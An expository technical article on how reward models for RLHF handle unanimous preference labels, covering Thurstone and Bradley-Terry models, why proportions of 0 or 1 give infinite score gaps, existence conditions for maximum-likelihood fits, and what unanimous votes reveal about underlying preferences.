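# Unanimous and near-unanimous preference labels in fitting reward models

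## Choice proportions, paired-comparison models and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers collect many of these comparisons, fit a reward model that converts them into numerical scores, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the technique with much of ChatGPT's early success. He now describes it as one part of a longer training process that also includes fine-tuning on example instructions and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers.

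The statistical models behind reward models are much older than language models. Psychologists and statisticians developed them to score qualities that can't be measured directly, such as the excellence of handwriting, by asking people to compare specimens two at a time. The models convert the share of judges who prefer one item into a difference between two scores. A share near 100% gives a very large difference, and a share of exactly 100% gives an infinite one. This is a problem because preference datasets contain many pairs on which every judge agreed. Anyone who fits a reward model has to handle these pairs somehow, even if only by stopping training early.

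If fifteen of twenty people prefer the first of two answers to a question, the choice proportion for that answer is 15/20, or 0.75. A reward model assigns one number to each answer, so some rule must convert 0.75 into a difference between the two answers' numbers. The two standard rules both rest on an assumption about why the other five people disagreed.

### Thurstone's model

A person who repeatedly compares the same two things does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, concluded that the impression an item makes, which he called the "discriminal process", varies from one occasion to the next. A handwriting specimen, for example, may look a little better than usual one time and a little worse the next. In his model, the item with the higher impression wins each comparison, and the distance between two items on the scale is the distance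 between their most common impressions.

In the more modern terms of Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, the quality of each option is a normal random variable, and a judge takes one draw from each and chooses the higher. The difference between the two draws is also normal. Its mean is μ_A − μ_B and its variance is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ is the correlation between the two impressions. If σ_AB is the square root of that variance and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, then

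P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / σ_AB), and so μ_A − μ_B = σ_AB · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the choice proportion and Φ⁻¹(p), the normal quantile or probit of p, is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

In this general form the problem has no solution, since every new pair brings a new unknown correlation. Thurstone worked through five cases with progressively stronger assumptions, and the last and simplest, Case V, came into common use. It assumes that all the spreads are equal and the correlations are zero. Then σ_AB is the same for every pair, and the score difference is the normal quantile of the choice proportion, times a constant. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that the correlations need only be equal. A shared correlation changes σ_AB by the same factor for every pair, which only changes the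 unit of the scores.

If an item wins fifteen votes out of twenty, its estimated lead over the other item is Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 0.67. On Thurstone's scale the lead would be 0.95, because he used the standard deviation of a single item as the unit, which multiplies the result by √2. Tsukida and Gupta set each item's variance to one half, which removes this factor.

Thurstone's law applied at first to one observer who judges each pair many times. In that case he treated the normal distribution as part of the definition of the scale. He considered it a real assumption when applied to a group of people, but a safe one as long as the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices". His *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applied Case V to a group of observers who each judged each pair only once.

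A proportion of 0.75 among twenty raters could mean that each would pick the first answer three times in four, or that fifteen always would and five never would. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores is the same in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that, with modern preference data, a single score fitted to pooled comparisons reflects an aggregation rule, which depends on the sampling and the loss function, rather than a neutral "human preference".

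### The Bradley-Terry model and the two link functions

The other rule gives each item a positive strength, π, and makes the chance that i beats j equal to π_i / (π_i + π_j). A split of fifteen votes to five corresponds to strengths in the ratio three to one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928 and its name to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who independently rediscovered it in 1952.

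With the logarithm of the strength as the score s, the model becomes

P(i chosen over j) = σ(s_i − s_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)), so s_i − s_j = log(p / (1 − p)), where p = P(i chosen over j).

Here σ without a subscript is the logistic function, and the logit of p is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For the twenty judges, the logit is log 3, or about 1.10.

In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If answer A beats B at three to one and B beats C at three to one, the model predicts that A beats C at nine to one, a proportion of 0.90. Thurstone's Case V adds normal quantiles instead (0.67 twice) and predicts 0.91. Telling those two predictions apart would take thousands of judgements.

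The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models resemble each other because both describe fluctuating impressions. Thurstone's fluctuations are normal, while Bradley-Terry's follow a Gumbel distribution, so the difference between two of them is logistic. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) applies this account to people who label language-model responses. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. This gives the Bradley-Terry model if the differences in bias are logistic and Thurstone's if they are normal.

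The link function is the curve that turns a score difference into a choice probability. It is normal (probit) in Thurstone's model and logistic (logit) in Bradley and Terry's. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) splits utility into a part that everyone shares, which determines which item most people prefer, and a private part, whose distribution determines the size of that majority.

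| Choice proportion | Odds | Probit (Thurstone, Case V) | Logit (Bradley-Terry) | Logit, rescaled to the probit's noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 : 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 : 1 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 9 : 1 | 1.28 | 2.20 | 1.21 |
| 0.99 | 99 : 1 | 2.33 | 4.60 | 2.53 |
| 0.999 | 999 : 1 | 3.09 | 6.91 | 3.81 |

The logits are much larger than the probits mainly because the standard logistic distribution is wider than the standard normal, with a standard deviation of about 1.81. The last column divides the logits by this value, as Tsukida and Gupta also do. After this rescaling, the logistic model gives slightly smaller gaps for moderate proportions and larger ones for proportions near 1.

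Both curves steepen as the proportion approaches 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.20 logits, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31, although the second change requires only nine judges in a thousand to switch sides. With twenty judges, the sixteenth vote for the first answer adds 0.29 to the gap, the nineteenth adds 0.75, and the twentieth makes it infinite. The slope of the logit is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at one half and about 1,000 at 0.999.

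The proportions that imply the largest distances are also the ones where a stray vote changes the estimated distance most. In 1927 Thurstone warned that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable as evidence about distance, and proposed weighting each estimated distance by the inverse square of its standard error. With equal numbers of judgements, his formula gives the distance estimated from 0.55 roughly nine times the weight of the one estimated from 0.99.

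Another reason to distrust the far end of the table is that the utility gap at 0.999 depends heavily on the noise distribution the analyst chooses. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice. That is reassuring in the middle of the range, but it is little evidence about 0.999, where the models differ by almost a quarter even after rescaling. Thurstone remarked that psychological scales rest on comparisons between things people can barely tell apart, and *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient* likewise recommends the two models for choices of similar utility. There are also other models to choose from. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Paired comparison model* describes a family by H. Stern, built on gamma distributions, that contains both models as special cases.

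Only differences between these scores are identified, because adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The assumed spread of the noise sets the unit. A gap of 1.10 is measured on a scale where the judges' disagreements follow a standard logistic distribution, and a different assumed spread would stretch or shrink every gap by the same factor. Tsukida and Gupta compare such a scale to Fahrenheit and Celsius, where both the zero and the size of a degree are conventions.

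With more than two items, the gaps must also add up, so that A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Observed proportions rarely satisfy this. Mosteller showed that the usual Case V procedure amounts to least squares on the quantiles. The alternative, maximum likelihood, picks the scores that make the whole set of votes most probable. This gives the same result as the transform in the table when there are only two items, and a compromise between the gaps implied by each pair when there are more.

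### Reward models and the cross-entropy loss

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. Lambert describes the standard construction, in which developers attach a small linear layer to a language model to convert its internal state at the last token into the reward. The reward gap is the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and it corresponds to s_i − s_j in the Bradley-Terry model.

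Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices probable. If Δ is the reward gap and p the target for a pair, the cross-entropy loss on that pair is

L(Δ) = −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(Δ)).

The fifteen-to-five pair can be entered as twenty rows whose targets are exactly 0 or 1 (hard labels), or as one row with the target 0.75 (a soft label). The average loss is the same function of the gap Δ either way. It is 0.69 at a gap of zero, falls to 0.56 at a gap of 1.10, and rises to 0.80 at a gap of 3, where the predicted proportion of 0.95 is well above the observed 0.75. The slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − p, the predicted proportion minus the observed one, so fitting stops changing the gap only when the two match. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) expresses the same fact by stating that minimising this loss minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the human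 votes and the model's predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from the other.

When a pair has one judgement and no tie, as is typical in preference data, p is 1 for the chosen response and the second term is zero. The loss is then −log σ(Δ), the form most papers use.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this loss to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and said which was better. A clear preference became a hard label, and a tie became a soft label of one half. The dataset excluded pairs that the contractor could not compare. The paper compares the resulting rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points likewise predicts who wins. (The gap of 1.10 logits is about 190 Elo points.) Christiano and colleagues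 also normalised the rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, on the grounds that the data leave the rewards' position undetermined. That is plainly right about the mean, but fixing the standard deviation is a stronger step because it replaces the unit that the noise assumption had supplied.

Reward modelling uses the same calculation as the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, but on quite different data. Sun and colleagues contrast it with the public leaderboards that rank chatbots, one of which covered 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. With that much data, each model can have its own freely fitted score. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for it. The network instead computes scores from features of the text, so votes on one pair also affect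 the scores of similar responses. Statisticians long ago used the same approach for sports teams and other items. When the score is a linear function of the features, the method reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two items' features.

### From rewards to a trained language model

Once the reward model is ready, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model against it. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards responses with higher scores. The scores are reliable only for text fairly close to what the judges saw, so the objective includes a counterweight, the KL penalty. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training maximises

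E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref a reference model, normally a copy from before this stage. The penalty grows as π moves away from π_ref, and β sets its strength. Besides keeping the language model where the reward model is accurate, Rafailov and colleagues note, it preserves variety in the output and prevents collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

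The exact solution to this objective is π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A reward gap of Δ between two responses therefore multiplies their relative odds under the reference model by exp(Δ/β). For the fifteen-to-five pair, the odds of the first answer over the second are multiplied by 3 when β = 1 and by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, when β = 0.1.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would serve equally well. This is correct for choosing the best of several finished responses, but not for the KL-penalised objective, where the difference in reward between two responses appears in an exponent and its size determines how far the language model moves from the reference model.

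Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around and wrote the reward in terms of the language model that would be optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt. It is hard to compute, but it cancels because it is the same for both responses and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. The remaining reward gap depends only on the probabilities that the two language models assign to the two responses. DPO puts that gap into the same loss, −log σ(Δ), and trains the language model on the pairs directly. The loss has no explicit KL term. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the KL constraint enters through the reference model in the gap.

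The targets are the same in DPO. For the fifteen-to-five pair taken alone, the DPO loss with β = 0.1 is lowest when the log-odds between the two answers have moved by 1.10/0.1, or about 11, from their value under the reference model. This multiplies the odds by the same factor of 59,049.

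## Why a proportion of 0 or 1 gives no finite score

When all twenty judges prefer the first answer, the gap is infinite under either link function, because the normal and logistic curves approach 1 but don't reach it at any finite gap. A proportion of 0 gives a gap of minus infinity, because swapping the two answers reverses the gap's sign.

The cross-entropy loss also has no minimum when the target is 1. It is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a reward model can attain a target of 1 only with an infinite reward gap.

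The effect of a unanimous pair on a set of scores depends on how the analyst fits them. The classical procedure transforms each proportion and then averages, so a single unanimous pair puts an infinite value in the table. Maximum likelihood fits all the pairs jointly, and a unanimous pair is often harmless. To illustrate both methods, suppose twenty judges compare three answers, two at a time. They prefer A to B by 20 votes to 0, B to C by 15 to 5, and A to C by 16 to 4.

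### Averaging the transformed proportions

The usual Case V procedure, which Mosteller identified as least squares, gives each item a score S, the average of its normal quantiles D_ij = Φ⁻¹(p_ij) against all the items, counting zero for itself. With three items,

S_A − S_B = (2·D_AB + D_AC − D_BC) / 3.

D_AC is 0.84 and D_BC is 0.67, but D_AB is infinite, so A's score is plus infinity, B's is minus infinity, and C's is −0.51. B's score is infinitely far below C's, although three quarters of the judges preferred B to C.

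To get a finite score, the analyst has to replace the 1 with a smaller number. Using 0.975 amounts to giving B half a vote out of the twenty.

| Substitute for 1 | D_AB | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 1.96 | 0.93 | −0.43 | −0.51 | 1.36 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.06 | −0.55 | −0.51 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.31 | −0.81 | −0.51 | 2.12 |

The A–B difference grows by more than half between the first row and the last, although no votes changed. B and C also swap places. B ranks above C only if the substitute is below about 0.986, so an arbitrary number the analyst chose for one pair determines the order of a different pair.

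Mosteller complained that comparisons between extreme items put "unsatisfactorily large numbers" into the table, and reported that people usually dropped every entry beyond about 2.0, which corresponds to a proportion of 97.7%. *A Least Squares Solution for Paired Comparisons with Incomplete Data* (Gulliksen, 1955) gave a quick way to compute scores from an incomplete table, intended for widely spread items with many 100-to-0 pairs. Mosteller also tried choosing scores to minimize the error in the predicted proportions, or in an arcsine transform of them, since both errors stay finite at 0 and 1. He dropped the idea because the results differed too little from the usual ones to be worth the work.

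### Fitting all the pairs at once

Maximum likelihood never transforms an individual proportion. For the example, it looks for the scores that maximise

20·log σ(s_A − s_B) + 15·log σ(s_B − s_C) + 5·log σ(s_C − s_B) + 16·log σ(s_A − s_C) + 4·log σ(s_C − s_A).

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, recall that at the solution each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 36 votes, B won 15 and C won 9. The scores that reproduce these totals put A 1.96 logits above B and B 0.52 above C, so A is 2.48 above C. The fit predicts that 88% of judges will prefer A to B.

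Widening the gap between A and B always improves the fit to the A–B votes. At the solution, the model predicts 17.54 votes for A over B, 2.46 fewer than the actual twenty. It also predicts 18.46 votes for A over C, 2.46 more than A received, and 12.54 for B over C, 2.46 fewer than B received. Widening the A–B gap further would make one or both of these last two errors worse. If the gap grew without limit, either A would move infinitely far above C, giving C's four wins over A a probability of zero, or B would move infinitely far below C, giving B's fifteen wins over C a probability of zero.

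The joint fit that gives 1.96 describes the judges poorly. The other two pairs alone imply that A leads B by only 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29 logits, which corresponds to a 57% preference for A. The joint fit misses all three observed proportions, predicting 88%, 63% and 92% where the judges gave 100%, 75% and 80%. A likelihood-ratio test of the fit gives 9.7 on one degree of freedom. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, a misfit this large would occur in about one in 500 datasets. The finite estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that all three answers lie on a single scale.

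This has little to do with the choice of link function. Maximum likelihood with Thurstone's normal curve gives an A–B difference of 1.14 probits, or 87%, which is smaller than every value in the table of substitutes.

Tsukida and Gupta recommend maximum likelihood because, they write, it does not suffer from the "0/1 problem", since the other terms in the likelihood keep the scores finite. This is true for A, B and C, but not in general. With only two options there are no other terms, so the estimate is infinite whenever the judges all agree, including in their own simulation of 25 judges and two options.

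### When a finite fit exists

Maximum likelihood gives finite scores if and only if, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits Zermelo and, in 1957, Ford with proving this. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states the condition using a graph with an arrow from i to j whenever i has beaten j. The fit is finite and unique if and only if the graph is strongly connected, which means that one can get from any item to any other by following the arrows.

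To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that no item in one group has ever lost to an item outside it. Adding the same positive constant to every score in the group doesn't change the predicted probabilities for comparisons within the group or between outsiders. It does raise the predicted probability of every observed result between the group and outsiders, because the group won all of those comparisons. A larger constant always improves the fit, so no finite set of scores is best.

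Conversely, if each group in every split has beaten the other at least once, then moving the scores of any two groups infinitely far apart reduces the probability of some vote that a judge cast to zero. The likelihood therefore falls to zero in every such direction, so it must peak at finite scores. Fang and colleagues add that the function is strictly concave, so it has only one peak.

Two groups that nobody has compared with each other also violate the condition, but the gap between their scores is arbitrary rather than infinite, because no vote constrains it. More comparisons between the groups solve that problem, but they make an infinite gap finite only if somebody votes the other way.

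The three-answer example meets the condition because A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, which makes a closed loop. Without its few wins, C would have no finite score.

| A–B votes | B–C votes | A–C votes | A–B gap | B–C gap | A–C gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–0 | 15–5 | 16–4 | 1.96 | 0.52 | 2.48 |
| 20–0 | 15–0 | 16–4 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 3.05 |
| 20–0 | 15–0 | 16–1 | 3.01 | 2.70 | 5.71 |
| 20–0 | 15–5 | 16–0 | infinite | 1.10 | infinite |
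| 20–0 | 15–0 | 16–0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If C loses its five wins over B but keeps its four over A, two of the three pairs are unanimous and the fit is still finite. Even one vote for C over A keeps it finite, but the gap is then 5.71, and removing that vote would make it infinite. A fit can therefore satisfy the existence condition and still be very fragile. If C instead loses its wins over A and keeps those over B, A has no losses and its score diverges. The votes between B and C still conflict, so their scores stay 1.10 logits apart.

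When all nine of C's wins are removed, none of the remaining votes keeps the scores finite. If the A–B and B–C gaps both equal t, the probability that the model assigns to the 51 remaining votes rises towards 1 as t grows but never reaches it. This probability is about 0.000002 at t = 1, 0.009 at t = 2, 0.53 at t = 4, 0.988 at t = 8 and 0.999996 at t = 16.

Changing the link function does not help. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) proves that the same condition is necessary and sufficient whether impressions are normal, as in Thurstone's model, or Gumbel, as in Bradley and Terry's. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) finds that, for a wider family of models, the condition is more likely to fail when comparisons are sparse or the true scores are far apart.

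How many judges does it take to be reasonably safe? *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a check that is stricter than necessary: the comparisons connect all the items, and every compared pair has at least one vote on each side. Suppose there are n items, the strongest is κ times as strong as the weakest, and each compared pair gets at least L judgements. Then the chance that the check fails is at most

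n(n − 1) · (κ / (1 + κ))^L.

For ten items whose strengths differ by at most a factor of nine, 72 judgements per pair bring this bound below 5%. The bound is pessimistic because the fit can still be finite when several pairs are unanimous. But a pair with only one judgement always fails the check.

### Finding the infinite gaps

When the answer is infinite, software that fits these models usually gives no warning. It runs until it reaches its step limit and then returns large numbers that depend on where it stopped. According to Butler and Whelan, the usual reason for reaching that limit is that some estimates do not exist. They propose looking for the infinite gaps before fitting the model.

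Their procedure starts with the graph of wins. It then adds an arrow from i to j wherever a chain of wins leads from i to j, however long the chain. A standard algorithm, due to Floyd and Warshall, does this in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of items. After that, the arrows between any two items settle what kind of prediction the fit will make:

- If arrows run both ways, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
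- If an arrow runs only from i to j, the fitted probability that i beats j is exactly 1.
- If there is no arrow in either direction, the data say nothing about the pair, and any probability fits equally well.

The analyst then removes the comparisons whose fitted probability is 1 and fits the rest as usual. The remaining scores are finite, but they are comparable only within a group of items that arrows connect in both directions.

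Butler and Whelan illustrate the procedure with four sports teams. Teams a and b play twice and win once each, and so do c and d. Then a beats c in the only game between the two pairs. Every team has a win and a loss, but neither a nor b has lost to c or d, so the fit puts a and b infinitely far above c and d. The fitted probability that b beats d is 1, although they have never played. An analyst who first looked for items with no losses would miss this problem.

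The same difficulty is familiar from logistic regression, where it goes by the name of separation. The Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression in which each comparison enters as a row with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for everyone else, and the coefficients are the scores. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, distinguished three kinds of dataset, which SAS's *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* describes as mutually exclusive and exhaustive. For paired comparisons they come to this:

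- In complete separation, some set of scores puts the winner above the loser in every comparison. All the fitted probabilities are 1.
- In quasi-complete separation, the best that any set of scores can do is to put no loser above a winner, with some winners and losers level. Some fitted probabilities are 1 and others are not.
- In overlap, every set of unequal scores gets at least one comparison wrong. All the estimates are finite.

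The last row of the vote table shows complete separation, and the row in which C keeps only its wins over B shows quasi-complete separation. The four teams also show quasi-complete separation, because a and b have to be equal.

Butler and Whelan then fit the same five games with one extra parameter, an advantage for the home team. The home team won each of the four games inside the two halves, and a beat c away from home. A large home advantage explains the first four results, and an even larger difference in strength between a and c explains the fifth. With the extra parameter, the fitted probability of every result is now 1, and the separation is complete.

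### Reward models and single judgements

Modern reward models have billions of parameters, and most of the comparisons they are trained on are judged only once. At the N log N rate that Sun and colleagues cite, estimating a separate score for each of a million responses would take roughly 14 million comparisons, up to a constant factor. A dataset that uses each of those responses once contains half a million comparisons.

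The structure of the comparisons is a bigger problem than the shortage of data. If every response had its own free score, the graph of wins would consist of half a million separate arrows, each from a chosen response to a rejected one. No path would lead back from the rejected response to the chosen one, so every gap would be infinite. Comparisons on other prompts would not supply a path either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged, so free scores for different prompts are unrelated. Asking a judge to rank four responses yields six comparisons per prompt, but they all follow the same ranking, so the top response never loses.

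Plenty of good data on other pairs doesn't prevent an infinite score. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first two options a thousand times, but compare the first with the third only once. The fit places the first option infinitely far above the third if it wins that one comparison, which has probability 0.73, and infinitely far below if it loses, which has probability 0.27. The thousand other comparisons don't prevent this because none of them involves the third option.

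Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted rewards predict new judgements arbitrarily badly. If each of n comparisons has a 1/n chance of involving the third option, the chance of exactly one such comparison is about 0.37, and multiplying by 0.27 gives 0.10, close to the theorem's 0.09. They also quote the classical result that maximum likelihood finds the true rewards if the number of comparisons grows while the chance of comparing each pair stays fixed. Preference datasets don't grow like that, because new comparisons mostly bring new responses. However, the theorem assumes that each option's score is fitted separately, which is not the case in a reward model.

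A reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, which can keep the fit finite even when every pair has only one judgement. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the reward is a linear function of response length alone. A hundred judges each compare a different pair of responses, and in every pair one response is a hundred words longer. If seventy judges choose the longer response, the fitted gap for a hundred extra words is log(70/30), or 0.85 logits. Every pair is unanimous, but the gap is finite because the same parameter has to fit all hundred judgements, including the thirty that favour the shorter response.

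With more features, a model has more ways to fit comparisons that would otherwise conflict. Let f be the vector of features of a response and w the weights that turn it into a reward. The data are completely separated if some w makes w · (f_chosen − f_rejected) positive for every comparison. If the last layer of the network has 4,096 features, any 4,096 comparisons with linearly independent difference vectors are separable, whichever responses the judges chose, because one can solve for weights that make every chosen response's reward exactly 1 higher than that of the rejected response. Real datasets are usually larger than that, but training also adjusts the features, and a big enough network can learn features that identify individual texts.

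Once the network ranks every training pair correctly, the same argument applies as for A, B and C. The last layer is linear, so multiplying its weights by ten multiplies every reward gap by ten. This keeps the responses in the same order and lowers the loss. Multiplying by ten again lowers it further, so no finite weights minimise the loss. In practice, the size of the gaps depends on when training stops and on any penalty on large weights.

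Contradictory labels can keep the score gap finite, but only if the network can't fit them all. If two judges see the same two responses and disagree, no reward function can satisfy both, and the gap for that pair has a finite optimum unless other comparisons shift it. If they disagree about two different pairs that merely look alike to a person, a flexible network may be able to fit both labels using some difference in wording. Preference datasets do contain inconsistent labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference made a reward model worse on its test set, that reversing their labels improved it, and that inconsistent annotation was the main cause. But when each pair has only one judgement, most inconsistencies are between different pairs, so a network can memorise them.

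Sun and colleagues prove that a suitably restricted neural network reward model can learn the true choice probabilities as the data grow. They measure its error with a KL divergence capped at a fixed maximum, because the ordinary KL divergence can be infinite. Without the cap, predicting 100% for a response that judges choose only 99% of the time would count as an infinite error.

If a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, and no pair has a tie or a soft label, its current parameters already separate the data and the loss has no finite minimum. A training accuracy of 80% does not show whether a finite minimum exists, because the remaining 20% may include real contradictions or may be labels that the network would have fitted with more training.

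## What a unanimous label shows about the underlying preference

A preference label comes from a few judges, but the reward gap is supposed to reflect everyone who might have judged. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) treats the votes on a pair as random draws from a population in which a fraction p prefers the first answer. If the judges are independent, all n of them pick that answer with probability pⁿ. When one person in five would dissent (p = 0.8), three judges still all pick the first answer 51% of the time, five judges 33% and twenty judges 1%.

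### What agreeing votes rule out

A unanimous vote is unlikely when p is low, so a unanimous vote is evidence against low values of p. The conventional 95% lower bound is the p at which n agreeing votes would have a 5% chance. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Agreeing votes | Lower bound on p | The same bound as a reward gap (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| 3 | 0.37 | −0.54 |
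| 5 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 3.49 |

Three agreeing votes don't establish that most people prefer the chosen answer. Twenty establish a preference gap of at least 1.8 logits. No number of agreeing votes puts an upper limit on the gap, because a preference probability of 1 always fits a unanimous vote perfectly.

The bounds are also a little generous, since they assume the analyst named the favoured answer before seeing the votes. When a population is evenly divided, five votes will all go to the same answer, whichever it is, one time in sixteen.

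The number of misleading labels in a dataset depends on how the true shares vary from pair to pair. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all pairs with three votes would be unanimous, but the favoured answer's true share would exceed 0.95 in only 19% of those. With twenty votes per pair, that share would exceed 0.95 in 66% of the unanimous pairs.

These labels are still correct on average. Over many draws, the mean of k/n is p, and the cross-entropy loss is linear in its target. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that any labelling scheme with the right average gives the same expected loss. A model that has to treat similar pairs alike can therefore learn 0.8 from labels that are all 0 or 1, as the reward model that used only length did. Problems arise when a flexible network fits each pair separately.

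### Why judges agree

A unanimous label can have several causes. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that it comes from a real consensus, in which nearly everyone would choose the same answer.

The most common reason for a unanimous label is that only one person voted. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat some of their comparisons after three days, and they chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. Judges who each pick a given answer 80% of the time would repeat their choices at that rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Where the original verdict was "slightly better", they chose the same side in 17 of 29 cases, which corresponds to picking a given answer about 71% of the time. The sample is small, and a mixture of firm preferences and random choices would give the same figures. But many of the judgements that people reversed after three days would have entered a reward model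 as a target of 1.

Judges may also share instructions or mistakes, in which case pⁿ no longer applies. Suppose that half the time all twenty judges follow the same cue, which favours the first answer with probability p, and otherwise they judge independently. The chance of a unanimous vote for that answer is then 0.5p + 0.5p²⁰. With p = 0.8 this is 41% instead of 1%, and the lower bound on p after twenty agreeing votes drops from 0.86 to 0.10. If the judges always followed a common cue, twenty votes would give no more information about p than one vote.

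It is hard to measure how much real judges have in common. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), reports that annotators from one vendor mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from another hedged more. The vendors' training may explain this, although the second vendor's prompts may also have been easier. AI judges agree with one another more than people do. On 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), pairs of language models agreed more than 90% of the time and pairs of people nearly 80%. Either greater accuracy or shared training data would produce that pattern.

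An AI judge can also give a near-certain label when repeated runs would disagree. Developers often use the probability that the judge assigns to answering "A" or "B" as the label. If the judge first writes out its reasoning and concludes that A is better, "A" is almost certain to come next, however close the decision was. Ten runs might reach A eight times and B twice, each with a probability near 1 for its own conclusion, so the 0.8 preference for A appears only across runs. Constitutional AI, an early method of training on AI feedback, clamped such labels for this reason.

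On a task with a checkable answer, a very large gap may be right. If one response gives 17 × 24 as 408 and the other gives 398, almost every judge who does the multiplication will prefer the first. The few dissenting votes are mistakes, and shrinking the gap to fit them would discard good information. Something similar may explain a result in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which compared the preference pairs that four AI judges' labels would produce. Overall, 91.7% of 1,220 pairs kept their direction, compared with 99.8% of the pairs decided by "answer behaviour", the quality on which the judges agreed most.

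Judges don't always check an answer, even when it can be checked. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined samples of pairs on which judges disagreed and found hallucinations or other errors in 14% of them in one dataset and 24% in another. Some judges had missed an error or thought it less serious than others did. If one judge can miss an error, all the judges of a pair can miss it and unanimously prefer the wrong answer.

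### How common unanimity is

Only a few public datasets have several votes per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes one of them, MultiPref, in which two domain experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference have three to five judges per pair. Halpern and colleagues also used PersonalLLM, where ten reward models stand in for people, and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit summaries. Most TL;DR comparisons have a single label, so they kept only those with at least two.

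| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Lower bound on p if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | 0.47 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 | 3 to 5 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | as low as 0.19 |
| Reddit TL;DR, multi-vote subset | 3,217 | 7.6 on average | 0.67 at the average |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (reward models) | 0.74 |

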